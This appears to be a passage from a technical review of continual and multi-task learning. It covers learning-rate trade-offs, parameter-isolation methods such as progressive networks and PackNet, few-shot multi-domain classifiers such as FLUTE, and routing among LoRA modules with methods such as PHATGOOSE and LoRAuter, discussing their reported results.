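SDFT takes about 2.5 times the computation and four times as long as standard fine-tuning, and it needs a parent that learns well from an example in its prompt. On science questions, a model with 3 billion parameters did worse with SDFT than with standard fine-tuning, while models with 7 and 14 billion did four and seven points better. Students sometimes copied the teacher's phrasing, such as opening with "Based on the text" when there was no text. SDFT also struggled to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length, because it is designed to keep the model close to its parent.

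### Train gently or train longer?

Lin and colleagues' advice to use a low learning rate seems to conflict with the dip and recovery that Ren and colleagues found. Ren's runs used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, fifty times the rate Lin preferred, and in one-epoch runs a lower rate made transfer to other subjects even weaker.

Both groups trained for a long time, though, and a low learning rate is not the same as a short run. Lin's 20 epochs on MedCalc, in batches of 16, come to about 12,600 updates, while Ren's main run had 640. The learning rate times the number of updates is 0.013 for Lin and 0.032 for Ren, so, roughly, a weight pushed steadily in one direction could travel about 2.5 times as far in Ren's run. By the square-root rule that Luo and colleagues used for random movement, Ren's weights could drift about 11 times as far as Lin's. The real gap is probably smaller, because Ren's batches were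 sixteen times as large, which makes each update less random. A long run at a low rate can therefore learn nearly as much with far less random movement, while a short run at a low rate learns little.

The choice depends mostly on the parent model and the purpose of the training. Lin's advice fits a parent model that already does well on general tasks and is being taught one more skill, using training data whose reasoning or labels it can mostly predict. Ren's advice to keep training fits a base model learning to reason at length, which requires changing how the model writes.

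Even for Lin's purposes, the learning rate can be too low. When the researchers trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a model specialised in programming, on mathematics, the best rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, and at 5 × 10⁻⁷ the model fell short on the target task. Neither group trained a base model on long reasoning at Lin's rate for many thousands of updates, which would connect their results.

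## What happens when parts of a model are reserved for particular datasets?

Gentler training reduces interference between tasks, and reserving parameters for each dataset can remove it altogether, because training on a second dataset can't change the parameters reserved for the first. However, a new task can't automatically use what the model has stored in reserved parameters. How much the new task gains depends on what the shared parameters have learned and on whether there is a good rule for reusing the reserved ones.

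### Two models with the same training error

Suppose a model must output 3 for one dataset and 5 for another. Its output is a shared number s plus a private number, p₁ for the first dataset or p₂ for the second. With the shared number alone, the best compromise is s = 4, which misses both targets by 1. Private numbers remove that interference, and they can do it in many ways, including these two:

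| | Shared s | Private p₁ | Private p₂ | Outputs for the two datasets | First output for a new dataset, with its private number at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 and 5 | 0 |
| Model B | 4 | −1 | +1 | 3 and 5 | 4 |

If the new dataset needs a value of 4.5, model A starts 4.5 away and model B only 0.5 away. The two models have the same training error and the same error on new test examples from the old datasets, because they give the same outputs there.

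A penalty on the private numbers distinguishes model A from model B. Adding λ(p₁² + p₂²) to the squared error, where λ sets the strength of the penalty, raises model A's total by 34λ and model B's by 2λ. For any positive λ, the total is lowest at s = 4, and the private numbers shrink to −1/(1 + λ) and +1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1, the outputs are 3.09 and 4.91.

Without a penalty, the result depends on how the model is trained. If all three numbers start at zero and have the same learning rate, gradient descent ends at s = 2.67. Training on either dataset changes the shared number, while each private number changes only with its own dataset, so s ends up with some but not all of the common part.

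The penalty helps only if new datasets resemble the old ones. For a dataset that needs 0, model A is exactly right from the start. In real networks, designers often limit the number of private parameters instead of penalising their size. This has a similar effect, because whatever doesn't fit in the private part has to go into the shared part.

### A new column for every task

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, gave each task a whole network of its own, called a column. After training on a task, they froze its column. The next task got a new column with random weights, plus connections from all the earlier columns. Layer i of column k computes

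h(i, k) = f(W(i, k) h(i − 1, k) + Σ U(i, k, j) h(i − 1, j))

where the sum runs over the earlier columns j. Here h is a layer's output, W holds the new column's own weights, U holds the weights on the connections from earlier columns, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. Training on task k changes only the W and U of column k, and no connection runs back to an older column. Forgetting is therefore exactly zero.

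The researchers trained game-playing agents on altered versions of Pong, on other Atari games and in three-dimensional mazes. They measured transfer as the area under the learning curve on the new task, as a percentage of the area for a network that learned only that task. Each cell gives the mean, then the median.

| Method | Pong variants | Atari games | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain only the output layer | 35 / 7 | 41 / 21 | 88 / 85 |
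| Fine-tune the whole network | 181 / 160 | 133 / 110 | 235 / 112 |
| New column beside a frozen random column | 134 / 131 | 96 / 95 | 185 / 108 |
| Progressive network with two columns | 209 / 169 | 132 / 112 | 491 / 115 |

By the medians, progressive networks learned new tasks only slightly faster than ordinary fine-tuning did, and their very high maze average must come from a few levels. Their clear advantage is that they can still do the old task. On Pong and the mazes, even a column of random weights helped, so part of the gain there came from having a larger network. (All the scores average the best three of 25 runs, which flatters every method.)

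Old columns can also slow learning on a new task. Among the 12 Atari games used as new tasks, progressive networks learned faster than a network trained from scratch in eight and more slowly in two. Transfer was worst when the new column relied entirely on the older columns' visual features and learned none of its own.

The number of parameters grows with the square of the number of tasks. Someone also has to specify which column to use, and a task without a column gets no benefit until training on it begins. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) revives the design but replaces the full matrix in each connection with a small low-rank one, as in LoRA. Each connection also has a gate, a number that training pushes towards 1 if the older column lowers the new task's loss and towards 0 if it doesn't. The number of connections still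 grows quadratically because every new column connects to every old one.

### Packing tasks into one network

Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, kept the network at a fixed size and divided up its weights:

1. Train the network on the first task. In each layer, set the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights to zero, then retrain the others briefly to recover the lost accuracy.
2. Freeze the surviving weights and train the zeroed ones on the next task. This task uses the frozen weights too, but can't change them.
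3. Set most of the new task's own weights to zero in the same way, freeze the survivors and continue with the next task.

A stored mask records which weights each task uses. Applying a task's mask restores the network exactly as it was when training on that task ended, so later tasks can't damage earlier ones. As with progressive networks, the user has to know which task an input belongs to.

Mallya and Lazebnik started from VGG-16, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, and added three tasks: telling apart species of bird, models of car and kinds of flower. These are error rates in per cent, with 75% of the weights freed each time:

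| Task | New output layer only | PackNet | Separate network per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 36.76 | 24.95 | 22.57 |
| Cars | 56.42 | 15.75 | 13.97 |
| Flowers | 20.50 | 9.75 | 8.65 |

PackNet performed nearly as well as four separate networks with about a quarter of the storage (595 megabytes against 2,173). Freeing weights at the start raised the error on the original task, ImageNet, from 28.42% to 30.87%, and the error stayed fixed after that.

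Each task leaves less capacity for later ones, though. If each task takes half of the free weights, 50% of the network remains after one task, 25% after two, 12.5% after three and about 0.1% after ten. PackNet can reserve a smaller share for later tasks. One version reserved half of VGG-16's 134 million weights for ImageNet, leaving 67 million. It then reserved a quarter of the free weights for each later task, leaving about 50 million and then 37 million.

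Even so, later tasks did worse. The error on cars was 16.00% when cars were the first task added, 18.34% when second and 19.91% when third. A later task has more frozen weights to reuse, but here that didn't make up for having fewer of its own. Mallya and Lazebnik recommend adding the hardest or least related task first, which requires knowing all the tasks in advance.

A task may not need many weights of its own if the shared part of the network is good. When the car task kept only a tenth of the weights available to it (5% of the whole network), its error rose from 15.75% to 17.84%. This suggests an alternative to PackNet's design, with one strong shared network and a very small private part for each dataset.

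### One shared network or eight separate ones

Few-shot image classification offers the clearest tests of that design on new datasets. The main benchmark is *Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019). Models train on classes from eight of its ten datasets, including ImageNet, handwritten characters (Omniglot), sketches (Quick Draw) and aircraft. The other two, Traffic Signs and the everyday scenes of MSCOCO, are used only for testing. Later studies added three more unseen datasets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each test task usually has five to 50 classes, none used in training, and at most 500 labelled support images.

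Most of the methods compared here classify images in the same way. A network turns each image into a list of features. The method averages the features of each class's support images into a centroid, then assigns a new image to the class with the nearest centroid. The methods differ in where the features come from.

The simplest choice is to share one network across all datasets. Triantafillou and Zhu's team trained such a network, a prototypical network, on ImageNet alone and then on all eight datasets. The extra data raised accuracy on new Omniglot characters from 60.0% to 79.6% and on new Quick Draw classes from 49.0% to 64.9%, but accuracy on new ImageNet classes fell from 50.5% to 44.5%. Accuracy did not improve on either unseen dataset, going from 47.1% to 46.5% on Traffic Signs and from 41.0% to 39.9% on MSCOCO.

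In *Selecting Relevant Features from a Multi-domain Representation for Few-shot Classification*, Dvornik, Schmid and Mairal (2020) trained eight separate networks, one per dataset. The networks were highly specialised. For example, the Omniglot network scored 92.4% on new Omniglot characters but 18.5% on ImageNet classes. For a new task, their method, SUR, multiplies each network's features by a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the eight weights in 40 gradient steps on the support images.

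This selection worked well for new classes from familiar datasets. On unseen datasets it did little better than the best single network. SUR scored 66.8% on CIFAR-10 and 56.6% on CIFAR-100, where the ImageNet network alone scored 66.3% and 55.7%. On MSCOCO it scored 52.4%, slightly below the ImageNet network's 52.8%. Only MNIST showed a clear gain, with 94.3% against 90.9% for the Omniglot network. (Early papers tested Traffic Signs inconsistently, so it is left out here.)

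When Dvornik and colleagues merged similar datasets and trained three networks instead of eight, accuracy rose on all eight seen datasets, including by 10.9 points on birds. Accuracy fell on four of the five unseen datasets, though mostly only slightly. Merging gave each network more relevant examples, but it didn't make the features more useful for the unseen datasets.

Liu, Hamilton and colleagues (2020), in *A Universal Representation Transformer Layer for Few-Shot Image Classification*, kept the eight networks and trained the selection rule itself. Their method, URT, computes a score for each network from the support images and turns the scores into weights αᵢ that add up to 1. The features for an image x are then

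φ(x) = Σ αᵢ rᵢ(x)

where rᵢ(x) is the output of network i. URT learns how to score the networks from many small tasks drawn from the eight training datasets, which makes it a form of meta-learning. It beat SUR on seen datasets, with an average of 77.3% against 75.6%, and was no better on unseen ones, at 64.5% against 64.7%. Dvornik and colleagues had warned of something like this. They expected an adaptation rule learned from the training datasets to work only on similar ones, and chose to fit SUR's weights afresh for each task.

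### FLUTE, a shared template with small private parts

Triantafillou, Larochelle and colleagues (2021), in *Learning a Universal Template for Few-shot Dataset Generalization*, built a middle course called FLUTE. It has a single network whose convolutional weights, which make up nearly all of it, are common to all eight datasets. The private part for each dataset is a set of normalisation parameters. For each channel of a layer, they multiply the signal x by one number and add another:

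γx + β

The network trains on all eight datasets together. Each image updates the shared weights and the γ and β of its own dataset only. Because γ and β have so few parameters, most of what the network learns has to go into the shared weights, much as the penalty pushed the common value into s.

For a task from a new dataset, FLUTE has no γ and β, so it makes some:

1. A small extra network, the Blender, examines the support images and estimates the probability that they came from each training dataset.
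2. FLUTE averages the eight stored sets of γ and β, using those probabilities as weights. If the Blender gives Quick Draw 0.7 and Omniglot 0.3, and their values of γ for some channel are 1.2 and 0.8, the new task starts with 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.08.
3. Six gradient steps on the support images adjust the new γ and β while the shared weights stay frozen.

The table gives average accuracy on new classes from the eight seen datasets and on the five unseen datasets.

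| Method | Networks | Seen datasets | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUR | Eight separate | 75.6 | 64.7 |
| URT | Eight separate | 77.3 | 64.5 |
| SUR, compact version | One, with shared weights trained on ImageNet only | 73.6 | 64.2 |
| URT, compact version | One, with shared weights trained on ImageNet only | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| Simple CNAPS | One, which computes its adjustments from the support images | 73.8 | 66.8 |
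| FLUTE | One, with shared weights trained on all eight datasets | 76.2 | 69.9 |

URT scored 1.1 points higher than FLUTE on the seen datasets, for which it had reserved networks, but FLUTE scored 5.4 points higher on unseen datasets and used about an eighth as many parameters.

FLUTE's 5.4-point lead over URT is an average over only five datasets. It won by 11.3 points on CIFAR-10, 10.2 on CIFAR-100, 7.3 on Traffic Signs and 0.8 on MNIST, and lost by 2.2 on MSCOCO. Treating the five as independent gives a standard error of about 2.6 points, and the two CIFAR datasets are hardly independent. FLUTE also adjusts its network to each new task, while URT only reweights fixed features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing.

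FLUTE's own variants are more informative about that. They changed the starting values of γ and β and left the shared weights as they were:

| Starting values for the new task | Seen datasets | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (γ = 1, β = 0) | 72.8 | 64.4 |
| ImageNet's stored values | 68.1 | 66.7 |
| The Blender's mixture | 76.2 | 69.9 |

From a neutral start, FLUTE did no better on unseen datasets than eight separate networks. Starting from ImageNet's values instead improved accuracy on datasets of photographs, such as CIFAR-100 (58.0% to 67.5%), but lowered it on others, such as MNIST (95.5% to 83.4%). The Blender, which mixes values from several datasets, reached 67.1% on CIFAR-100 and 95.6% on MNIST, about as good as the better start for each. Using only the values from the most similar dataset worked almost as well. So reserved parameters can help on a new dataset, provided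 suitable ones are chosen.

FLUTE's shared weights also had to come from varied data. When they were trained on ImageNet alone, with the Blender still choosing the starting point, accuracy on unseen datasets fell 12 points to 57.8%. That drop probably overstates the benefit of variety, because the ImageNet-only network scored 46.9% on new ImageNet classes, while the compact version of SUR, a similar design with weights also trained only on ImageNet, scored 56.4%. FLUTE's advantage over compact SUR on unseen datasets is 5.7 points.

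### What pretrained vision models changed

All of these networks were small and learned only from the benchmark's training data. Hu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning*, started from larger networks pretrained elsewhere. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet without labels averaged 67.4% on Meta-Dataset with no training on its tasks at all. FLUTE's average over the ten original datasets is 71.8%, but eight of them had supplied its training data. (The pretrained network had an advantage too, since Meta-Dataset holds out some ImageNet classes for testing and the pretraining included them.)

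Hu and Li's team later trained one network on small simulated tasks and, for unfamiliar datasets, fine-tuned all of it on each task's support images. They concluded that this fine-tuning is necessary when a new task is far from the training data. It is sensitive to the learning rate, so they chose the rate using five extra labelled tasks from each dataset.

By 2025, general pretraining outperformed methods with dataset-specific parts in some comparisons. *Few-shot Classification as Multi-instance Verification* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 80.4% on Meta-Dataset's datasets other than ImageNet, using an off-the-shelf transformer pretrained without labels. A method that adds small task-specific adapters to an older network, ResNet-34, averaged 76.2%. The transformer scored higher on birds (91.8% against 83.4%) and lower on Omniglot (78.6% against 82.6%). The two methods use different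 networks, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from pretraining.

When there is enough labelled data, a shared network can now perform well with very few parameters reserved for each dataset. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a frozen network with 7 billion parameters that averages 93.0% on twelve small image datasets, with only one linear layer reserved for each. Those layers were trained on ordinary training sets, which is an easier test than learning from a few examples. In *Who Needs Labels?* (2026), fine-tuning DINOv3 gave inconsistent gains over leaving it frozen, and it lowered performance on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs.

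Adaptation methods also add less when the shared network is stronger. In *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (2026), a meta-learned method beat the plain use of pretrained features by a wider margin with the small ResNet-18 than with the much larger ViT-H. Pretrained models can still do poorly on unfamiliar data, though. *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning via Multi-View Collaborative Optimization with Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, without giving it any examples of the new classes. CLIP did moderately well on satellite pictures of familiar things such as rivers and houses, but poorly on datasets further from everyday images. Researchers still use the test with eight seen and five unseen datasets, and *FAD* (2025) includes URT and FLUTE among its baselines.

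### Task-specific neurons in language models

In a language model, the usual reserved part is a LoRA module, and combining several of them for a new task is a problem in its own right. Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, asked whether a model already contains parts that matter mainly to one task. They looked at neurons in the feed-forward blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately, and gave each neuron a relevance score for each task:

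R = |∂L/∂ω · ω|

Here ω is the neuron's output and L is the loss on the task's data. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the neuron's output were zero. If the output is 2 and the loss rises by 0.1 for each unit of output, the score is 0.2. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly with the neuron's output and that the neurons are independent of one another.

Leng and Xiong defined task-specific neurons as the top 10% of neurons for a task. They tested this definition on Llama-2-7B by switching neurons off in a model fine-tuned on many tasks, and by training only the chosen neurons in the original model. Each figure averages six tasks. Classification scores are accuracy, and generation scores measure overlap with a reference text.

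| Model | Classification | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on many tasks | 87.7 | 45.6 |
| The same, with a random 10% of neurons off | 84.8 | 42.3 |
| The same, with the task's top 10% off | 76.0 | 32.0 |
| Original model | 53.3 | 19.8 |
| After training a random 10% of neurons | 54.8 | 22.5 |
| After training the task's top 10% | 83.2 | 37.0 |

In Bloom-7B, a different language model, switching off one task's neurons also hurt performance on that task more than on the others. The neurons are therefore important to their tasks, but "task-specific" is a little strong, because every task has a top 10% of neurons and those sets can overlap.

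How much the neurons used for different tasks overlap isn't settled. In *SelectInfer*, Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) recorded the 40% of neurons in Llama 3.2 3B that were most active during question answering, summarising and translation. They report overlaps between tasks of 68% to 72% in one measurement and 24% to 26% in another that they describe in almost the same way. They use both general and task-specific neurons to run models on small devices, and they measured neuron activity, not transfer after fine-tuning.

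To test transfer directly, Leng and Xiong then trained Llama-2-7B on three classification tasks or three generation tasks, varying the share of task-specific neurons that training could change. They tested each model on its training tasks and on six other datasets. Three of the six have new data for the same kinds of classification problem, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews after training on shopping reviews. The other three have new data for the same kinds of generation problem.

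Scores on the training tasks peaked when 70% of the neurons were trainable for classification and 50% for generation, then fell as the share increased. With a separate model for each task, scores kept rising, which suggests that interference between tasks caused the drop. Scores on new classification datasets also kept rising with the share of trainable neurons, whether the model had trained on classification or generation, as did scores on new generation datasets after training on generation. Choosing the best share for the training tasks would therefore reduce performance on some new ones. Training on classification gave no transfer to generation at any share, which matches what Yang and colleagues found for single-task fine-tuning.

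(Anyone checking these results should know that the caption of the paper's table of training and test tasks swaps two labels. It calls the scores on training tasks "generalization" and the scores on other tasks "specialization", the reverse of the definitions in the text.)

Leng and Xiong attribute the transfer to overlap, because training more neurons also changes more of those that matter to the new task. To separate overlap from the number of neurons trained, they always trained 10% of the neurons and varied how many of those belonged to the test task. Raising the overlap from 10% to 100% increased accuracy on the new classification datasets from 80.2% to 82.2%. The original model averaged 52.4%, so nearly all the gain was already present at 10% overlap. They also needed data from the test tasks to identify those tasks' neurons, which a developer wouldn't have for a truly unseen task.

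They turned the idea into a continual-learning method, neuron-level continuous fine-tuning (NCFT), which trains only the current task's neurons and freezes the rest. Unlike PackNet, it doesn't protect a neuron that an earlier task also used, so some forgetting remains. A weighted version measures how similar the current input's task is to each earlier task, and scales each earlier task's neurons accordingly when the model runs. These are average accuracies on all the tasks after training on the last one:

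| Method | Four tasks | Eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, one task after another | 47.1 | 34.6 |
| NCFT | 71.3 | 70.0 |
| Weighted NCFT | 73.3 | 72.0 |
| O-LoRA (keeps the updates for different tasks at right angles) | 76.1 | 71.6 |
| Separate model for each task | 77.2 | 84.5 |

Both versions prevented most of the forgetting, but on eight tasks they still scored more than 12 points below separate models. The weighting resembles FLUTE's blending and could in principle be used for a task that has no neurons of its own, but Leng and Xiong tested it only on tasks the model had already trained on.

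## Can a collection of specialised modules handle a task none of them was trained on?

LoRA modules are small files that are easy to share, so many people train one on a single dataset and publish it. *Learning to Route Among Specialized Experts for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Muqeeth, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 17,000 published modules on Hugging Face. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) reports over 2,300 for Llama 2 7B alone. The owners often keep their training data private. A user may have a task that no module covers, and few or no labelled examples of it.

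A collection of specialised modules could help with an unseen task through similarity, if one module was trained on a task so close to the new one that it works there almost unchanged. It could also help through composition, if the new task needs skills from different modules and the system manages to combine them. Composition would be far more useful, because a few dozen modules could then cover thousands of combinations. A higher score on an unseen task isn't enough to tell which of the two produced it.

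### From choosing one module to routing every token

The simplest method picks one module by text similarity. It converts some of each module's training examples into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. For a new query, it finds the closest stored example and uses the module trained on that example's dataset. It can't do better than its best module, and texts with similar wording can need different skills.

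Another method averages all the modules, replacing BAu with (1/N) Σ BᵢAᵢu for N modules. It doesn't require any data or choosing among modules. With 36 modules, though, each contributes only a 36th of the update it was trained to make, so the average retains little except what many modules have in common.

LoraHub gives each module its own weight wᵢ and finds the weights by trial and error on a few labelled examples of the new task. The layer then computes

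Wu + (Σ wᵢBᵢ)(Σ wᵢAᵢ)u

LoraHub sums the modules' A matrices and B matrices separately, then multiplies the two sums. With two modules and weights of one half, the product is ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁). Each module's own update is scaled to a quarter of its strength, and two of the four terms multiply matrices that were not trained together. LoraHub uses the same module weights for every input, and it is a few-shot method because finding them takes labelled examples.

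Routing chooses modules separately for each token at each layer. It can choose at each layer because a published LoRA module is a set of small modules, one beside each weight matrix it adapts. A router can use one module for the question and another for the answer, whereas FLUTE's Blender mixed its stored parameters once for a whole image task. A method called Arrow routes this way without any training. For each module, it calculates the input direction that BA amplifies most, and it favours the modules whose directions best match the current input u.

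### How PHATGOOSE routes a token

Muqeeth and colleagues built a router called PHATGOOSE that trains a little more than Arrow does:

1. Each contributor trains a LoRA module on one dataset (for 1,000 steps in the experiments) and then freezes it.
2. The contributor puts a gate in front of the module at each layer and trains only the gates, for 100 steps on the same data. The layer now computes Wu + BAu × σ(vᵀu), where v is the gate's vector and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Since v starts at zero, the gate starts half open. Training then turns v towards the inputs on which the module helps.
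3. The contributor publishes the module and its gate vectors and keeps the data.
4. When the combined model runs, each layer standardises the input u and every gate vector v by subtracting the vector's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A module's score is the dot product of the two standardised vectors.
5. The layer keeps the two modules with the highest scores, divides both scores by √n, where n is the length of u, and applies softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1.
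6. The output is Wu plus the weighted sum of the two modules' updates.

In an invented example, a layer has n = 4 and three modules, for reviews, questions and translation. The input u = (5, 5, 1, 1) has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, so normalising it gives (1, 1, −1, −1).

| Module | Gate vector v | Standardised | Score | Score / √4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | (3, 3, 1, 1) | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.64 |
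| Questions | (3, 2, 1, 2) | (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0.36 |
| Translation | (2, 0, 2, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.00 | – | dropped |

The token therefore gets 64% of the review module's update and 36% of the question module's. The weights may differ for the next token or layer. Real layers are much wider, which makes the weights more sensitive to small differences in alignment. With n = 2,000, a gap of 0.05 in cosine similarity gives the better-aligned module about 90% of the weight.

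The gate has to be trained after the module. On a smaller T5 model, training both together lowered the average score on held-out tasks by 5.6 points. Muqeeth and colleagues suspect that the module then adapts to its own gate, which makes the gate less useful for comparing modules.

### Results with 36 and 166 modules

The parent was a 3-billion-parameter version of T5, an older language model. One collection had 36 modules, one for each dataset used to train T0, a single model trained on all 36 together. The other had 166 modules from a larger set of datasets. The first test used the eleven datasets held out from T0's training, which cover kinds of task missing from the 36, such as entailment. The larger collection has no score on this test because it includes modules trained on those eleven datasets. The other two tests were BIG-bench Hard and BIG-bench Lite, which are sets of varied puzzles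 and questions. All figures are averages in per cent.

| Method | T0 held-out, 36 modules | Hard, 36 | Lite, 36 | Hard, 166 | Lite, 166 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One module by text similarity | 50.0 | 30.9 | 33.6 | 31.4 | 33.1 |
| Average of all modules | 45.4 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 34.0 |
| Arrow | 55.1 | 33.6 | 34.5 | 30.6 | 29.6 |
| PHATGOOSE, untrained gates (average input as v) | 50.2 | 33.8 | 35.8 | 33.5 | 34.0 |
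| PHATGOOSE | 56.9 | 34.9 | 37.3 | 35.6 | 35.2 |
| T0, trained on all 36 datasets together | 51.6 | 34.9 | 36.6 | – | – |
| Best single module for all tests, chosen with hindsight | 52.8 | 32.3 | 39.9 | 34.6 | 38.6 |
| Best module for each test, chosen with hindsight | 57.2 | 42.2 | 43.5 | 45.5 | 46.5 |

On T0's held-out datasets, PHATGOOSE scored within 0.3 points of what choosing the best module for each test with hindsight would achieve, and it beat T0 by 5.3 points without pooling the 36 training datasets. That lead has a standard error of about 2.5 points if the eleven held-out datasets are treated as independent, but three of them are rounds of the same entailment benchmark. About four-fifths of the lead comes from three datasets (COPA, Story Cloze and CB), and T0 was 11 points ahead on another. T0 was also developed by other researchers and trained in a different way, so the comparison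 doesn't isolate the effect of routing.

The BIG-bench results are less impressive. A plain average of all 36 modules did slightly better than PHATGOOSE on the Hard set, and on the Lite set one well-chosen module, used for everything, beat every router in both collections. The table leaves out T5 without modules, so it can't show how much any of the methods adds to the parent model.

### Why a larger collection need not help

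Going from 36 modules to 166 lowered PHATGOOSE's score on BIG-bench Lite from 37.3 to 35.2, and the scores of all other automatic methods fell there too. On BIG-bench Hard, PHATGOOSE gained 0.7 points. The score from choosing the best module for each test with hindsight rose by about three points on both sets, so the extra modules were useful, but the routers failed to find them.

Finding the right module gets harder as the collection grows. Suppose the most useful module outscores any one other module 99% of the time, and that these comparisons are independent. It then outscores all the others 70% of the time when there are 35 of them, but only 19% of the time when there are 165. If the modules are averaged instead, each new one dilutes the rest.

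The effect also depended on the task. With the larger collection, PHATGOOSE's score on counting objects rose from 20.4 to 41.0, and several other reasoning tasks improved. Its score on translating invented languages fell from 25.1 to 13.2, and it also did worse on questions about Hindu mythology and other tests of knowledge. Muqeeth and colleagues suggest that reasoning benefits from mixing more skills, while answering a knowledge question depends on the few modules that have memorised the relevant facts, which are harder to pick out in a larger collection. That is a guess made after seeing the scores, but it raises the question of whether a system can join two facts held in different modules, which can be tested directly.

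### Two facts in two modules

Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a collection of specialised modules usually can't handle a task none of them was trained on. For example, if one module has learned that Ann's spouse is Ben and another that Ben lives in Oslo, the collection may still be unable to answer a user who asks where Ann's spouse lives.

Chen and colleagues analyse a very simple transformer in which a module that edits one fact works like a key with an instruction attached. The more the layer's input resembles the key, the more strongly the module adds the new answer and subtracts the old one. The key of the first module is "Ann, spouse", and the key of the second is "Ben, lives in". The question contains "Ann", "spouse" and "lives in", so it partly matches both. With both modules switched on, the change in the output is

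a × (Ben − Ann's old spouse) + b × (Oslo − Ben's old home)

where a and b measure how well the question matches each key. The right answer needs a = 0 and b = 1. If all the vectors have length one, the formulas in the proof give a of about 0.41 and b of about 0.57, so the output is a blend of a person and a city.

Better weights don't solve this. Increasing the second module's weight would favour Oslo, but only by luck. If that module also stores the fact that Dev lives in Rome, the question matches that key just as well, because it mentions neither Ben nor Dev. Oslo and Rome are then favoured equally. To tell them apart, the model would have to find Ben first and then use Ben to look up the city, but nothing in this network passes the result of one lookup to the next. The same argument applies to LoraHub's weights and Arrow's routing, because both change a and b.

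The proof covers only one layer with one attention head, mostly random frozen weights, and modules that change only the output matrix. A real language model has dozens of layers, so the proof does not rule out an early layer finding Ben and a later one finding Oslo. It also does not rule out the model writing "Ben" in its answer and then continuing from there.

Chen and colleagues tested this on six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They made up 100 chains of person, spouse and home, phrased each question in 50 ways, and kept some phrasings for testing. They trained one module on who is married to whom and another on where people live. The test asked where a person's spouse lives and told the model to reason step by step. Accuracy stayed below 10% for every model, with both real and invented names, whether they averaged the two modules or routed between them with Arrow.

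Adding a third module, trained directly on where people's spouses live, raised Arrow's accuracy to between 19% and 100%, with higher scores for larger models and familiar names. Because that module was trained on the same chains in other wordings, this result measures only whether the router can pick the right module. Averaging the three modules gave at most 57% accuracy.

One control weakens the case against combining modules. A single module trained on both sets of facts also failed, with accuracy between 0% and 11%. Much of the difficulty must therefore come from chaining newly trained facts, not from storing them in separate modules. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that routing alone will produce such chains, but it doesn't show that splitting the facts across modules lowered accuracy.

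In a second experiment, which is closer to ordinary use, Chen and colleagues trained one module on school mathematics problems and another on versions of those problems with one extra condition, then tested the pair on versions with two extra conditions.

| Accuracy on problems with two extra conditions, % | Parent alone | Average of both modules | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 5 | 10 | 9 |
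| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 47 | 24 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 68 | 34 | 27 |

The modules helped the weak general model a little and cut the scores of the mathematics models by half or more. The smaller mathematics model had solved 12% of the problems by writing code. With the modules on, it never did so, because their training solutions were all in ordinary prose, and its share of calculation errors rose from 29% to 56%. This is the same loss that a single fine-tuning run can cause. (The test had only 100 questions, but the drops are far too large to be chance.)

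### Routing through known tasks

Dhasade and colleagues route in a different way. Their method, LoRAuter, compares a query with tasks instead of with modules:

1. Collect up to 200 labelled examples for each of a set of known tasks, and find the module that does best on each. To save time, test every module on a few examples, drop the worst, and test the others on more.
2. Average the embeddings of some of a task's examples to get one list of numbers that represents the task.
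3. Compare the new query with these task representations, take the three closest tasks, and turn the similarities into weights with softmax.
4. Run the best module for each of those tasks and add up their updates with these weights.

LoRAuter does not need the modules' training data. Dhasade and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 with 48 tasks and one module per task. To simulate an unseen task, they removed its module and its examples, then scored each method as a percentage of the removed module's performance. With the 7-billion-parameter model, LoRAuter reached 88.4%, compared with 83.2% for LoraRetriever, which chooses modules by text similarity, 82.0% for Arrow and 67.8% for LoraHub. With the 13-billion-parameter model, its lead over LoraRetriever shrank to 0.9 points. Replacing the 48 modules with 1,567 public ones of unknown origin lowered LoRAuter's score only from 88.4% to 85.7%, so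 routing through a fixed list of tasks may scale better to large collections.

The 88.4% averages ten groups of tasks that behave very differently. These are the scores for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Group | With the task's own module | LoRAuter without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| Commonsense | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| Questions from memory | 44.0 | 47.5 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 51.0 | 54.0 |
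| Translation (BLEU) | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| Entailment | 73.1 | 64.0 |
| Paraphrase | 63.5 | 53.5 |
| Turning data into text (ROUGE-L, overlap with a reference) | 56.6 | 43.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.7 | 47.3 |
| Reading that needs commonsense | 70.0 | 39.0 |

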